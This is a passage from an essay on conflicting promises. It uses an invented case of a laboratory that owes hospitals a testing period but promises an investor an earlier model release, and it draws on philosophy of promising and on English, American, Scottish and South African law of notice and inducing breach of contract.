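### An unspoken exception for the earlier promise

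If you promise to mow a neighbour's lawn and your child goes into hospital that day, you don't have to mow it. *Promises and Consent* (Heir, 2025) uses this example to argue that almost all promises carry unstated conditions, a point the philosopher W. D. Ross had made in 1939. When such a condition fails, the promisor owes nothing, not even the next best thing that may be due when a promise is merely outweighed.

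The promise to the investor might likewise mean "we will release by 1 September unless our promise to the hospitals forbids it". Heir writes about promises to do things that require consent at the time, such as having sex or giving an organ, but Heir's tests for whether a promise is conditional apply more widely. One considers what the promisor probably meant, what a reasonable promisee would have understood, and whether an apology for not performing would seem out of place. If it is still unclear, Heir favours the morally less troubling reading, much as American courts read an ambiguous statute to avoid a constitutional problem.

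Knowledge of the earlier promise matters because it affects how a reasonable promisee would have understood the later one. Only an investor who knew of the earlier promise could have taken the later one to contain an exception for the hospitals. Such an exception would also let the laboratory keep its word to everybody, which is a good reason to look for one.

This reading fits the invented case poorly, however. When the investor paid, the testers already had the model, and their six months ran until December. With the exception, the laboratory would have to release in September only if the hospitals gave up part of the testing period. Somebody might pay a little for that promise, but an investor who bargains for a date expects more than that.

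The exception is much more plausible if the investor pays in January, when the laboratory expects to finish the model by mid-February. Testing would then end in mid-August, two weeks before the promised date. The laboratory could keep both promises, and both sides might naturally assume that testing comes first. If the model isn't ready until June, an investor who knew about the testing should not be surprised to wait until December. The investor has no claim to the $20 million unless the laboratory also promised to finish the model on time.

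The difficulty comes when the parties discuss the conflict openly. Suppose the investor asks about the hospitals during the negotiations and the laboratory assures it that the model will come out in September regardless. Their agreement can't contain an unspoken exception that they considered and rejected. Yet this investor knew exactly what it was accepting and behaved worse than the one who paid in January. If knowledge affected a claim only by adding unspoken conditions, the investor who behaved worse would keep its claim and the fairly innocent one would lose it.

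Owens might explain the brazen investor's position by which considerations a promise is meant to exclude. He thinks a promise to go on holiday with him stops binding you if you suffer a serious enough injury, because it was never meant to make you disregard your health. The September promise in the open negotiation was meant to make the laboratory disregard the hospitals. Owens and Thomson disagree about whether a promise can succeed in doing that, and reading the words more carefully won't settle it.

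### A claim that the investor should not press

The groom in Owens's example may have a duty to let his friend stay in Australia. If he does, the friend must still owe him attendance, since a promisor who owes nothing needs no release. Similarly, the investor might have a sound claim to September but be wrong to insist on it.

Hallie Liberto, whose work Heir discusses, defends a duty of this kind for certain promises. If a friend promises you that she will have a child, Liberto thinks you must reject the promise, because accepting it and holding her to it would give you control over a decision that should remain hers. This reasoning protects the promisor's freedom, and it doesn't carry over easily to a company that has sold a release date for $100 million. If the investor has to give way, it is more likely to be for the hospitals' sake.

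The hospitals need less from the investor than a full release, which would mean giving up both the September date and any compensation for missing it. They need the laboratory to hold the model back until December, and once it has, they have no obvious reason to care whether it pays the investor $20 million. Their claim therefore supports a duty for the investor not to insist on the September date, but that duty doesn't extend to forgiving the debt.

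The prospect of that debt might still harm the hospitals. A laboratory that expects to owe the investor $20 million if it waits has a reason not to wait. If it also expects to owe the hospitals $40 million if it releases early, waiting is still cheaper. But if it thinks the hospitals will never sue, it may release early to avoid paying the $20 million. An investor who threatens to collect would then be pushing the laboratory to break its promise to the hospitals, and they would have good reason to ask the investor to stop.

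A duty to give way seems least fair when the person asking for the favour caused the trouble. Suppose C promises the book to A, knowing about B, and then tells A that any decent person would let C off. C may be right about what A should do, but C is in no position to demand it. The best explanation is that any duty A has is to B. Likewise, the laboratory could not accuse the investor of wronging it by sending a bill in December.

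Roth (2016), in *Intention, Expectation, and Promissory Obligation*, argues that accepting a promise partly involves intending that the promisor keep it and communicating that intention. You can accept a promise while realising that you might later waive it, but you can't properly accept it while knowing that you will, just as you can't intend to go swimming while knowing that you won't. Roth adds that an insincere acceptance creates no obligation.

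If this is right, an investor who sees from the start that it must give up the September date, and intends to, has not properly accepted the promise. It should decline the date or bargain for a payment in case of delay. Only an investor who intends to hold the laboratory to September can end up with a claim that it ought not to press. Roth's theory is controversial, though. Sharadin (2017), in *Two Problems for Accepting as Intending*, argues that the similarities between accepting and intending on which Roth relies create difficulties for the theory.

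### Sharing responsibility for the breach

The investor's knowledge affects what it can ask of the laboratory, and may also give the hospitals a complaint against the investor. The argument would be that the laboratory wrongs the hospitals by releasing the model in September, the investor knowingly contributes to this wrong, and people who knowingly contribute to a wrong owe something to its victim.

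The investor does seem to contribute to the broken commitment by accepting. On Thomson's account a promise creates no claim until the promisee accepts it, so the laboratory's obligation to release in September is partly the investor's doing. Liberman argues that one reason not to promise to do something wrong is that people are usually motivated to keep their promises, so promising makes the wrong more likely. The same reason applies to accepting such a promise. If the investor had declined the September date, the laboratory would have had one less reason to break its word to the hospitals.

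Roth's theory would tie the investor to the breach more closely, because the investor would intend the September release and not merely foresee it. Roth draws no conclusion about complicity, and the investor could reply that it intends only the release and would welcome the hospitals' agreement to it. That reply is fair while the hospitals might still agree, but it becomes less convincing once they have refused and the investor continues to insist.

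How much the investor contributes to the hospitals' $40 million loss depends on why the laboratory launches in September. In one version, the laboratory has already chosen that date and puts it in the standard terms it offers every investor. Making an investor who signs those terms pay the whole $40 million would be harsh, since the model would have come out on the same day without that investor. In another version, the laboratory plans to wait until December and brings the date forward only because the investor refuses to pay otherwise. The investor's demand then causes the loss, and it is natural to hold the investor responsible along with the laboratory.

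That investor might still have a smaller duty. It has gained $20 million from a breach it saw coming, and it could owe the hospitals that gain even if it does not owe them their loss. This is not obvious either, because customers who buy the model in September also profit from the early release, and some of them will have read the promise to the hospitals. Few people would say that these customers owe the hospitals anything. The investor differs from them because it holds a promise of early release, and so has given the laboratory an obligation to do what it had promised the hospitals not to do.

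Owens's book example is a difficulty for the view that accepting a promise while knowing of an earlier, conflicting one always makes a person complicit in the breach. A asks for C's promise as well as accepting it, but A's need may be so much greater than B's that asking was reasonable. Perhaps A owes B an apology, or the use of the book afterwards. If A owes no more than that, knowingly contributing to a broken promise is not always a serious wrong, and the contributor's reason matters. Courts have had to draw their own line between making a deal and taking part in a breach.

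### Which effects can hold together

A promisee can be complicit even when the promise is void. In the coup example, the villain who accepted the offer to kill the President has no claim, but shares the responsibility if the President dies. The book example suggests that a promisee with a valid claim can also be somewhat complicit, since A could hold C to the promise and still owe B an apology. Whether the investor keeps its claim is therefore a separate question from whether it is accountable to the hospitals.

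Thomson holds that fault in accepting a promise destroys the claim. Owens resists this by arguing that A is not at fault, because C is entirely responsible for the mess. He could have made the weaker argument that A shares the fault but C should not benefit from it. On that view, the investor's fault would give the hospitals a complaint but would not save the laboratory $20 million. This seems more attractive than either Thomson's or Owens's position, at least where the investor only wanted an early launch and was not helping the laboratory manufacture an excuse.

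If the promise is void, there is nothing to reduce, read an exception into or release. An unspoken exception and a duty to give way also cannot both apply to the same facts, because where the exception applies the investor has no claim to give up. Heir uses this point against Liberto, arguing that a promisee has no duty to reject a promise that already contains the right condition. But the exception suits the investor who paid in January and then met an overrun, while the duty to give way suits the one who heard the laboratory say that it would ignore the hospitals. That duty is compatible with weaker assurance, so an investor might have to give up the September date and then recover less than $20 million for it.

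Persuasion makes little difference to most of this. An investor who silently accepts the laboratory's own date has the same grounds for doubting it as one who proposed the date, and the same reason to respect the hospitals' position. Persuasion can even help the investor's claim, since one who bargained hard for September can more easily deny that the promise contained an unspoken exception. But persuasion may be decisive for complicity. Knowledge alone does not make the investor a participant in the laboratory's breach, since the hospitals' patients may know just as much without being participants. The investor has to contribute something to the breach, and it is disputed whether accepting the promise is enough.

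## Buying with notice of someone else's right

Courts have long dealt with buyers who knew that someone else had an earlier right to what they were buying. The earlier right generally takes priority, because a seller cannot pass on more than it has. The main exception protects a bona fide purchaser, who gives value in good faith and without notice of the earlier right. Such a purchaser would keep a field bought from a dishonest seller, but a buyer who paid the same price knowing of the earlier right might have to hand it over.

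### What the buyer has to show

The classic English case is *Pilcher v Rawlins*, from 1872. Trustees had lent £8,373 of a family's money to Robert Rawlins, who gave them legal title to land as security. The family had an equitable interest, a right that the courts of equity would enforce against whoever held the legal title, subject to the exception at issue in the case. By 1856 only one trustee was alive. He secretly transferred some of the land back to Rawlins, who hid the earlier mortgage and used that land as security to borrow £10,000 from new lenders. The two men seem to have shared the money. When the family discovered the fraud, they sued to have their right put ahead of the new lenders'.

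The court let the lenders keep their security because the law treats a mortgage lender as a purchaser. Lord Justice James said that such a purchaser had "an absolute, unqualified, unanswerable defence". Another judge thought ordinary people would see the sense in this, because the family had trusted a man who turned out to be a rogue, while the lenders had taken competent advice. It would be hard to explain to the lenders why they should lose their money over a deed they could not have discovered.

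A buyer must have given value to use this defence, so someone who receives the land as a gift doesn't qualify, however innocent. The buyer need not have paid full price, but James said that a court could question buyers closely about what they had paid, to test their honesty. Good faith is a separate requirement, and later judges have cited the case for the point that a buyer without notice might still lack it. Most disputes, though, are about notice.

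It also matters when the buyer found out. Xu (2014), in *The Offside Goals Rule and English Equity*, explains that the traditional English rule protects only a buyer who has no notice until the legal title passes. If a buyer has paid in full but hears of the earlier right the day before the formal transfer, he takes the land subject to that right. In *Pilcher*, Lord Hatherley suggested that what a buyer learned after paying might not matter in itself. James replied that he had never understood how a buyer could be allowed to take title from someone the buyer knew to be breaking a trust.

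### Knowledge, inquiry and the register

Actual knowledge is the simplest kind of notice. The investor who read the laboratory's promise to the hospitals had it.

A buyer can also have notice of a right without knowing about it. *Trusts and Titles* (2009) explains that courts of equity treated buyers as having notice if they unjustifiably failed to make an inquiry or inspect a deed that would have revealed the right. Lawyers call this constructive notice, and it often depends on what a visit to the land would have shown. In a bar examination answer published by the Texas Board of Law Examiners (2019), an owner had not recorded her deed and had only mown the lawn and planted some trees. There was no fence or building, so a later buyer probably had no reason to ask whose land it was.

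*Pilcher* limited constructive notice. The judge below had held that the lenders had notice of every deed on which their title depended, including the one the fraudsters had hidden. The appeal judges held that the lenders did not have notice of the hidden deed, because no reasonable inquiry would have uncovered it.

A public register makes it easier to define what a buyer must check. The law treats buyers as knowing what is in a register they are required to search, even if they didn't look. A promise on a laboratory's website is somewhat different, because nobody has a general duty to read company websites. But an investor about to spend $100 million would normally read the laboratory's website, and a court that applied constructive notice to promises might well say the investor should have read it.

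### One plot, two deeds

American states have recording statutes, which rank competing deeds to the same land. The title insurer Stewart's *Underwriting Manual* (2005) says they are meant to protect later buyers against secret transfers and preserve a reliable history of each title. UTCLE's *Notice*, a guide to Texas title standards, describes the three main kinds. Under a race statute, the first person to record wins, regardless of what anyone knew. Under a notice statute, a later buyer who had no notice wins even without recording. Under a race-notice statute, a later buyer must have had no notice and must also record first to win.

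Suppose an owner sells a plot to Ana on 1 March and gives her a deed, which she does not record until 15 March. On 10 March the owner sells the same plot to Ben, who also pays and receives a deed. Ben records his deed either on 12 March, before Ana, or on 20 March, after her.

| Ben's position | Race | Notice | Race-notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had no notice, records 12 March | Ben | Ben | Ben |
| Had no notice, records 20 March | Ana | Ben | Ana |
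| Knew about Ana, records 12 March | Ben | Ana | Ana |
| Knew about Ana, records 20 March | Ana | Ana | Ana |

If Ben knew about Ana's deed, he can win only under a race statute, and only by recording his own deed before she records hers. The other statutes exist to protect people from deeds they don't know about, and Ben knew about Ana's. A race statute sometimes lets a buyer like Ben win so that courts never have to determine what he knew.

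Stewart also describes statutes with a grace period, which let the earlier buyer win by recording within a fixed time. With a grace period of 15 days, Ana would win by recording on 15 March, even against an innocent Ben who had recorded on the 12th.

### Buying from an innocent buyer

Suppose that the plot is in Texas, which has a notice statute, and that Ben had no notice of Ana's deed, so he took the plot free of it. In June he sells to Carla, who has heard about the deed from Ana. Carla still keeps the plot because, under the shelter rule, someone who buys from a bona fide purchaser gets that purchaser's rights, even if they know of the earlier claim. The Texas examination answer applies the rule to a woman who bought a lot in a foreclosure sale. She did not qualify as a bona fide purchaser, but the previous owner had.

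The US Supreme Court recognised the same exception in *Boone v. Chiles* (1836). It said that a buyer with notice of an earlier equitable right holds the property as trustee for the owner of that right, unless the buyer's title comes from an innocent purchaser.

The rule protects Carla for Ben's benefit, though she may not seem to deserve it. Without it, Ana could make Ben's plot almost unsaleable by telling every possible buyer about her deed. The same reasoning would apply if an investor who had never heard of the hospitals sold its stake, together with the September promise, to a fund that knew about them. The fund should have whatever claim the investor had, because otherwise publicity about the hospitals would reduce the value of a promise the investor had accepted innocently.

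### When the earlier buyer has only a contract

The hospitals have only a promise, whereas Ana had a deed and the family in *Pilcher* had an interest in the land. The hospitals are more like a buyer who has signed a contract for a house but has not yet received the house when the seller signs a second contract with someone else.

The earlier contract does not make the later one void, a point that STBB's *Property Law Update* (2021), a South African law firm's bulletin, calls well known. Each buyer has a personal right, meaning a right against the seller rather than in the house, although Hobbes would have said that the later buyer got nothing. Ownership generally goes to whoever first obtains the transfer.

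English law traditionally protects the earlier buyer by giving them a property right as well as a contractual one. Xu explains that if a court would order the seller to complete the sale, the buyer has an equitable title as soon as the parties make the contract. A later buyer then has to qualify as a bona fide purchaser, as the lenders did in *Pilcher*.

Scots law has no equitable titles. The seller remains the only owner until a buyer registers, so a later buyer who registers first has bought from the true owner. It is not obvious why this buyer's knowledge of the earlier contract should matter. Lord Low, a Scottish judge, objected in 1895 that people who knew of such an obligation "knew also that it did not affect the lands".

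When a seller sells the same property to two buyers, Scottish courts let the earlier buyer have the transfer to the later buyer set aside if the later buyer acted in bad faith. They call this the offside goals rule because in *Rodger (Builders) Ltd v Fawdry* (1950) Lord Justice-Clerk Thomson compared the later buyer's title to a goal scored from an offside position. The earlier buyer in that case had been slow to pay, and the seller sold the land again. The later buyer knew the terms of the first contract but had apparently believed the seller's assurance that it had ended. The court held that this belief did not protect the later buyer. Lord Jamieson said that a buyer who fails to make an inquiry he is bound to make is in bad faith, even if he has done nothing morally wrong.

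MacLeod, in *The Offside Goals Rule and Fraud on Creditors*, offers an answer to Lord Low. An insolvent debtor who gives property to friends to keep it from creditors commits a kind of fraud, although nobody has been deceived. The creditors have only personal rights, and the friends never owed them anything, yet the law lets the creditors undo the gifts. MacLeod thinks that a seller who sells twice defeats the earlier buyer's right in much the same way, and that a later buyer who knows about it takes part. Paying a full price is usually a defence in the insolvency case, because the creditors can be paid from the money as easily as from the property, but it is no defence in a double sale, because the earlier buyer wants that particular house. The hospitals are like the earlier buyer, because the investor's $100 million makes the laboratory richer but doesn't get the model tested.

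South Africa reaches a similar result through its doctrine of notice. In *Meridian Bay Restaurant (Pty) Ltd v Mitchell SC NO* (2011), a developer sold units in a hotel building using a plan that showed 86 sections totalling 5,886 square metres, with the restaurants, kitchens and parking as shared property. The plan he later registered showed 120 sections totalling 14,420 square metres. He had turned much of the shared property into units for companies he controlled, without enlarging the building. Those companies failed, and their liquidators sold several of the new sections, all of which ended up with Meridian Bay. It knew exactly what the unit-owners were complaining about, and the contracts of sale mentioned the dispute.

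Judge Ponnan, writing for the Supreme Court of Appeal, upheld an order returning the sections to the unit-owners as shared property. Normally a court might cancel the transfer and let the earlier buyers claim from the original seller. But the seller was insolvent, so the unit-owners would have had to claim alongside its other creditors, who might have received a windfall. The court therefore let them claim directly from Meridian Bay, with which they had no contract. Ponnan accepted that the doctrine of notice may be an anomaly that fits neither property law nor the law of civil wrongs.

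Under article 1198 of the French Civil Code, as translated by French Business Law, the buyer who first takes possession of a movable thing has priority, as does the buyer of land who first publishes a formally executed title. In both cases, the buyer has priority even if their right arose later, provided they are in good faith.

### How much the buyer must know, and when

Scots law requires more of buyers than South African law does. A Scottish buyer who has reason to inquire and doesn't can lose the land, and MacLeod complains that the courts have never made clear what triggers the duty to inquire or how a buyer can fulfil it. South African law gives constructive notice little or no role in these cases. The earlier right prevails only if the later buyer knew of it, which includes deliberately ignoring the obvious, or foresaw that it might exist and went ahead anyway.

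The case is harder when the later buyer doubts whether the earlier contract still binds. The buyer in *Rodger* lost even though he may have believed that the first contract was over. In the English case *Smith v Morrison and another; Smith v Chief Land Registrar and others*, reported in the Estates Gazette, the later buyer of a farm knew that someone else claimed to have a binding contract for it. He searched the register, found nothing and applied for registration within the period that the search protected. The court held that honest doubt about the other claim was consistent with good faith, and he won.

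A buyer may also learn of the earlier contract between signing their own and registering. In *Alex Brewster & Sons v Caughey* (2002), a Scottish judge found that the later buyer had acted in bad faith throughout, but he indicated that finding out after signing would also have been enough. Traditional English law agrees, as Xu points out. Many Scottish lawyers think this is unfair to, say, a developer who hired architects and builders before learning of the earlier contract.

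MacLeod has the better argument here. A buyer who knows of the earlier contract before signing can avoid the conflict by not signing, but one who finds out afterwards is already a creditor and commits no fraud by accepting what the seller owes. An investor who hears about the hospitals a week after paying for the September date is in the second position, and it would be odd to treat that investor like one who had read the promise first.

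The treatment of ordinary creditors supports this distinction. Ponnan describes an earlier case in which a man who owed money to a bank sold his holiday house to a company controlled by his mother-in-law. The bank knew of the sale but had the house seized to satisfy its judgment before the company became the owner. The court upheld the seizure. It feared that debtors would otherwise invent earlier sales, and that nobody would bid at auctions if bidders could lose the property because they knew of such a claim. The bank was also only collecting a debt it was already entitled to collect.

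### Contracts that give no right to the land

Even where the later buyer knew about the earlier contract, these rules protect only some contracts. In the Scottish case *Wallace v Simmers* (1960), a son bought his father's farm subject to a right for his parents and sister to live there as long as they wished. After the parents died, he sold the farm to a buyer who had been told about the sister's right. The court let the buyer evict her. It held that the offside goals rule protected only a right that its holder could turn into a right in the land itself, and the sister had only her brother's permission to stay.

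MacLeod explains the result by asking what setting the sale aside would have achieved. The brother had never promised to transfer anything to his sister, so putting the farm back in his name would not have helped him perform a transfer. MacLeod adds that it would not have given him possession either, so he still could not have let her live there.

Later cases have tested this limit. In *Gibson v Royal Bank of Scotland* (2009), a Scottish judge protected an option to buy that its holders had already exercised, and doubted whether the rule needed such a rigid test. In *Spearhead Property Holdings Ltd v E&D Motors (Pty) Ltd* (2009), the Supreme Court of Appeal of South Africa considered a tenant's option to buy the property it leased. The tenant can generally claim a transfer from a new owner who took the property knowing of such an option.

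The South African courts have gone further. Ponnan discusses a farm that belonged to a partnership but was registered in the name of one partner, who sold it without the other's consent. The other partner had no contract to buy the farm, only a right to veto its sale, but the court thought that right similar enough to a right of first refusal to deserve the same protection. The hospitals' right is more like this one, since they also hold a promise that the laboratory will not do something without their agreement. But the partner's veto was over the sale of the farm, so a court could still remedy a breach by undoing the sale.

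### The farm that sold for £500

England had the most elaborate doctrine of notice and then largely abandoned it for land. *Midland Bank Trust Co Ltd v Green* (1981) best shows the consequences. According to e-lawresources' *Midland Bank v Green*, Walter Green gave his son Geoffrey an option to buy Gravel Hill Farm in 1961. Geoffrey could have registered it under the Land Charges Act 1925 but didn't. In 1967, after a family disagreement, Walter sold the farm, worth about £40,000, to his wife for £500 to defeat the option.

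The Land Charges Act 1925 made an unregistered option void against someone who bought the land for money or money's worth. LawTeacher's *Midland Bank Trust Co Ltd v Green (No. 1)* (2021) recounts that the trial judge held that the sale to the wife was genuine and defeated the option, but the Court of Appeal reversed him. The House of Lords restored the trial judge's decision. Lord Wilberforce found no requirement of good faith in the Act. Part of the reasoning, according to CaseMine's *Strict Interpretation of Land Charges Act 1925 in Midland Bank Trust Co*, was that such a requirement would have forced courts to inquire into buyers' motives. Relying on a right that Parliament had conferred was not fraud.

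In South Africa, Geoffrey would probably have got the farm if his mother knew of the option. In England, he needed only to register the option. Estates Gazette's *Armstrong & Holmes Ltd v Holmes and another* reports a case in which the court ordered a later buyer to sell the land to the holders of a registered option. Geoffrey still had a claim against his parents, as *Midland Bank Trust Co Ltd v Green (No 3)* later confirmed, but it was for damages for conspiracy, not for the farm.

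The case for the English approach is that people who buy land need to know what they are getting. If a buyer's knowledge counts, any buyer may face a lawsuit over what somebody mentioned at a meeting years ago, and honest buyers bear that risk too. Xu argues that Scotland should abolish the offside goals rule for this reason, and reports that the Scottish Law Commission has considered doing so. The earlier party can usually protect itself by registering, which is much cheaper than a trial about what the buyer knew.

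On the other hand, a register exists to inform buyers of rights they might otherwise miss. Voiding Geoffrey's option against a buyer who already knew of it serves that purpose only by encouraging other people to register. South Africa's rule seems a reasonable compromise. It depends only on what the buyer actually knew or foresaw, so a buyer who had no suspicion of an earlier right faces little risk, and it would have stopped an informed buyer from taking a £40,000 farm for £500.

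The argument for certainty is weaker for promises because the hospitals, unlike Geoffrey, had no register they could have used to protect themselves. But the lack of a register also makes it hard for investors to search for earlier promises, which is a good reason to hold investors only to what they knew or deliberately avoided learning.

### One farm and two promises

All these rules determine who gets a single asset. The laboratory's case would be closely comparable if it had agreed to sell the hospitals a particular block of shares and then transferred the same block to an investor who knew of that agreement. A court could then take the shares from the investor and give them to the hospitals.

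In the invented case, the laboratory promised the hospitals that it would behave in a certain way, but never promised them the model or a stake in the company. The investor received a stake that nobody else had a right to, along with a promise about a date. Cancelling the sale of the stake would not get the hospitals any more testing, just as cancelling the sale of the farm would not have given the sister in *Wallace* a right to stay there.

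Innocence also protects the investor less than it protected Ben. A bona fide purchaser takes the land free of the earlier right, but an investor who had never heard of the hospitals would still have no right to make them give way, because the laboratory would owe them the six months of testing whatever the investor knew. The rule that an innocent buyer wins therefore does not simply carry over to promises, and it would be a mistake to assume that the rule against informed buyers does.

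The property cases also do not settle what an informed buyer can recover from the seller. When Meridian Bay lost its sections, the court decided who should own them but not whether it could get its money back from the seller. If both contracts in a double sale are valid, as STBB says, the buyer who does not get the property may still have a claim for the price or for lost profit.

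## When the second party is liable for inducing a breach

If the laboratory releases the model in September, the hospitals can sue it for breaking its promise. The investor promised them nothing, so to recover from it they must show that it committed a wrong of its own. English and American courts recognise a tort (civil wrong) that may apply, called inducing breach of contract. In outline, someone commits it by knowingly and intentionally causing another person to break a contract with a third party.

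The tort protects a promise only if it is part of a contract. We will therefore assume from here on that the hospitals paid the laboratory for the six months of testing, which makes the laboratory's promise to them part of a binding contract.

### A singer and two theatres

In November 1851 the singer Johanna Wagner agreed to appear the following season at Her Majesty's Theatre in London, which Benjamin Lumley ran. Lumley was to pay her £300 in advance by 15 March 1852. Frederick Gye, who ran the rival Royal Italian Opera at Covent Garden, had been trying to engage her since January 1851. According to his evidence, as reported in The Spectator, he went to see her in Hamburg in April 1852, learned that the £300 had not arrived on time and concluded that Lumley had broken the contract. He offered her £2,000 for two months at Covent Garden, half of it in advance, and she accepted.

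Lumley asked the Court of Chancery to stop Wagner from singing for Gye and to stop Gye from accepting her services, as The Spectator noted that month. According to Household Narrative, a monthly news digest, the court decided that Wagner's contract with Lumley still bound her. Lumley did not have to pay the £300 on the exact day to keep the contract in force, and in any case the parties had agreed to let the date pass. Wagner sang for neither manager.

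Lumley also wanted damages from Gye. English law had long allowed a master to sue anyone who lured away a servant, but Gye's lawyers argued that Lumley had no case even if everything he alleged was true. In June 1853 three of the four judges ruled for Lumley, according to The Spectator. Mr Justice Coleridge dissented because he thought an artist who contracts to perform a specific work is not a servant.

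Mr Justice Erle gave the broadest reason for the ruling, which was that anyone who procures the violation of another person's right is a joint wrongdoer. Lord Hoffmann built on this principle in *OBG Limited and others v. Allan and others* (2007), a House of Lords case that is now the leading English decision on the tort. He called Gye's liability accessory, meaning that Wagner broke the contract and Gye was answerable for his part in her breach.

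The 1853 ruling settled only that Lumley could sue. He still had to prove his allegations to a jury, at a three-day trial in February 1854. He claimed £30,000. The jury heard that his theatre had taken £45,924 in 39 nights with the soprano Jenny Lind in 1847, but only £2,800 in 56 nights without Wagner in 1852. According to Household Narrative, the judge, Lord Campbell, asked the jury whether Wagner's contract with Lumley was still in force when Gye engaged her, whether Gye induced her to break it, and whether he knew at the time that it was still binding. The jury answered yes to the first two questions and no to the third, so Gye won.

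Gye was wrong about the contract, as the Court of Chancery had decided. But he made his offer before that decision, and the jury was not persuaded that he knew Wagner was still bound. The Spectator's *The Gye and Lumley Moral* said that if he did not know, his offer was no more objectionable than an ordinary bid at an auction.

### What the hospitals would have to prove

*Tort of Inducing a Breach of Contract (Collatory Case)*, by the barrister Simon Hill (2025), sets out the five requirements that the English Court of Appeal listed in *Northamber v Genee World* (2024). For the investor to be liable, the laboratory must break its contract with the hospitals, and the investor must induce the breach by persuading, encouraging or assisting the laboratory. The investor must know of the contract and know that its conduct will have that effect. It must also intend the breach, as an end in itself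 or as a means to another end, and have no lawful justification.

The second party is liable for inducing a breach only if a breach actually occurs. English courts once went further. When a union cut off a Torquay hotel's oil supplies in the 1960s, the Court of Appeal held that the hotel could sue for interference with its supply contract, even though a clause in the contract excused the supplier from delivering. The House of Lords rejected this approach in *OBG*, because nobody can be an accessory to a breach that never happened. An investor that urges an early release all summer therefore owes the hospitals nothing under this tort if the laboratory waits until December, or if the hospitals agree to a September release.

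Preventing someone from performing a contract is also different from inducing them to break it. The night before a motor show in Glasgow, employees of the tyre maker Dunlop took a rival's tyres off two cars and fitted their own. Dunlop knew that the car maker had contracted to show its cars with the rival's tyres. It was liable because it had tampered with somebody else's cars to harm its rival, but it had not induced the car maker to do anything. The judges in *OBG* classified this as a separate tort, which requires unlawful means. Someone who bought every widget on the market so that Thomson's manufacturer could not supply company C would commit neither tort, because buying widgets is lawful.

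The knowledge requirement that defeated Lumley is still strict. Lord Hoffmann said that people are liable only if they realise that the act they bring about will be a breach. In *British Industrial Plastics v Ferguson* (1940), a company's former employee offered the defendant details of one of its secret processes. The defendant knew that the employee had to keep trade secrets, but held the eccentric opinion that a process belonged to the employee if he could patent it. An appeal judge remarked that the trial judge had vindicated the defendant's honesty "at the expense of his intelligence". The courts still held that he was not liable.

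Courts treat a deliberate refusal to inquire as knowledge. Otherwise, this rule would reward people for staying ignorant. In *Emerald Construction v Lowthian* (1966), union officials threatened a building contractor with a strike unless he ended a subcontract for labour. They knew that the subcontract existed, but not how soon he could lawfully end it. Lord Denning said that knowledge of the terms was unnecessary if the officials had the means of finding out and deliberately disregarded them, like a man who turns a blind eye. The officials wanted the subcontract ended whether or not that meant a breach. The defendant in the plastics case, by contrast, considered whether there would be a breach and wrongly concluded that there would not. Lord Hoffmann considered that a different state of mind from blind-eye knowledge, and said that even gross negligence does not amount to such knowledge.

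The tort is therefore easier on careless people than the rules on buying land. An investor whose lawyers never thought to read the laboratory's website would not be liable for inducing a breach, but one that told its lawyers not to look, for fear of what they would find, could be.

Intention is a separate requirement. In Lord Hoffmann's view, someone intends a breach if it is their end or their means to an end, but not if they merely foresee it as a consequence. Gye would probably have preferred to engage Wagner without any breach, but he still intended it because it was his means of getting her. In *Millar v Bassey*, a singer broke her contract with a recording company, which then had to break its contracts with the musicians who were going to accompany her. The Court of Appeal let the musicians' claim against her proceed. Lord Hoffmann thought this was a mistake, because those further breaches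 were neither her aim nor her means of achieving it.

A defendant can also be liable without wishing the victim any harm. A miners' union called a strike to push up the price of coal, believing that the mine owners would gain as well. It was still liable because it intended the miners to break their employment contracts.

### The financier who asked

One of the three appeals in *OBG*, *Mainstream Properties v Young*, concerned a Mr De Winter, whose position was very like an investor's. Mainstream was a property development company in Derbyshire, and its owner, Mr Moriarty, left the running of it to a working director, Mr Young, and a manager, Mr Broad. In 2000 the two men took for themselves a chance to buy development land at Findern, although they had a duty to obtain it for the company. They bought the land through a joint venture with Mr De Winter, who put up the money and without whom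 they could not have bought it.

De Winter knew that both men worked for Mainstream and that their duties to the company might conflict with the venture. When he asked them about this, they said Mainstream had been offered the site and had turned it down. This was untrue, but the trial judge found that De Winter, whom he considered cautious, genuinely believed it. The men had given him a similar but more truthful assurance about another project the year before, and that project was going smoothly.

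Mainstream won against its two employees but lost against De Winter at every level. In the House of Lords, its lawyer argued that the assurance should not have satisfied De Winter, because two full-time executives were not free to develop the site themselves even if Mainstream had rejected it. The lawyer said De Winter had therefore relied on his own mistake about the law. Lord Nicholls replied that nobody can intend to induce a breach while honestly believing that there will not be one, however muddled the belief. Mainstream also argued that De Winter had induced the men to break their duty to give the company their full time and attention. But it had not made that claim at trial, where nobody had asked De Winter whether he thought the men were free to work on the venture, and the House refused to consider it.

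The later buyer in the Scottish case of *Rodger* had also accepted a convenient assurance that an earlier contract was no obstacle, and it lost the land. The different results are defensible because *Rodger* was about who should have the land, and the earlier buyer's right to it did not depend on the later buyer's honesty. De Winter's honesty mattered because Mainstream wanted damages from it as a wrongdoer.

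De Winter asked only the people who wanted his money, though he could have asked Moriarty, who would have told him the truth. If he had avoided Moriarty because he expected an unwelcome answer, he would have been turning a blind eye. The judges found that he had not decided to do this, and his good experience with the earlier project makes that finding easier to accept. An investor would have a similar defence if it believed the laboratory's statement that the hospitals had agreed to three months of testing, but the defence would be much weaker if the investor had seen the hospitals' public complaint the week before.

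### Is making the deal enough?

Only De Winter's state of mind was in dispute, not his part in the breach. An informed investor, by contrast, knows about the breach and must argue that it did too little to cause it. It might say that it only accepted what the laboratory offered. English judges have argued since the 1940s about whether this is a defence.

New cars were scarce after the Second World War. To stop people reselling them at inflated prices, the British Motor Trade Association made every buyer promise not to resell for twelve months. In *British Motor Trade Association v Salvadori* (1949), dealers who could not get cars through authorised channels bought them from people who had just made this promise, and resold them for far more than the original price. The dealers argued that they had not induced a breach, because the sellers were already willing to sell.

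Mr Justice Roxburgh answered that knowingly taking any active step that helps a breach happen was enough, and that agreeing to buy, paying and taking delivery were active steps. He added that the sellers would break their promise only if the price was high enough, so a dealer who offered that price induced them to break it. He also saw that the dealers' argument would make liability depend on whether the buyer or the seller spoke first. Both might be hostile to the association, and both would no doubt say that the seller did.

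Seven years earlier, the Court of Appeal had reached a different result in *Batts Combe Quarry v Ford*. A man sold his quarry and promised to stay out of the business within 75 miles for ten years. Three years later he gave his sons more than £7,000, which they used to buy and run a quarry nearby. He had broken his promise, but the court held that the sons had not procured the breach merely by accepting his gift.

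In *DC Thomson v Deakin* (1952), Lord Justice Jenkins agreed with *Salvadori* that someone who makes a deal knowing it is inconsistent with an earlier contract commits the tort, even if the contract breaker needed no persuading. Textbooks came to treat this as a separate form of the tort. Roach (2016), in *Card & James' Business Law*, lists inconsistent dealing alongside direct inducement and two kinds of intervention.

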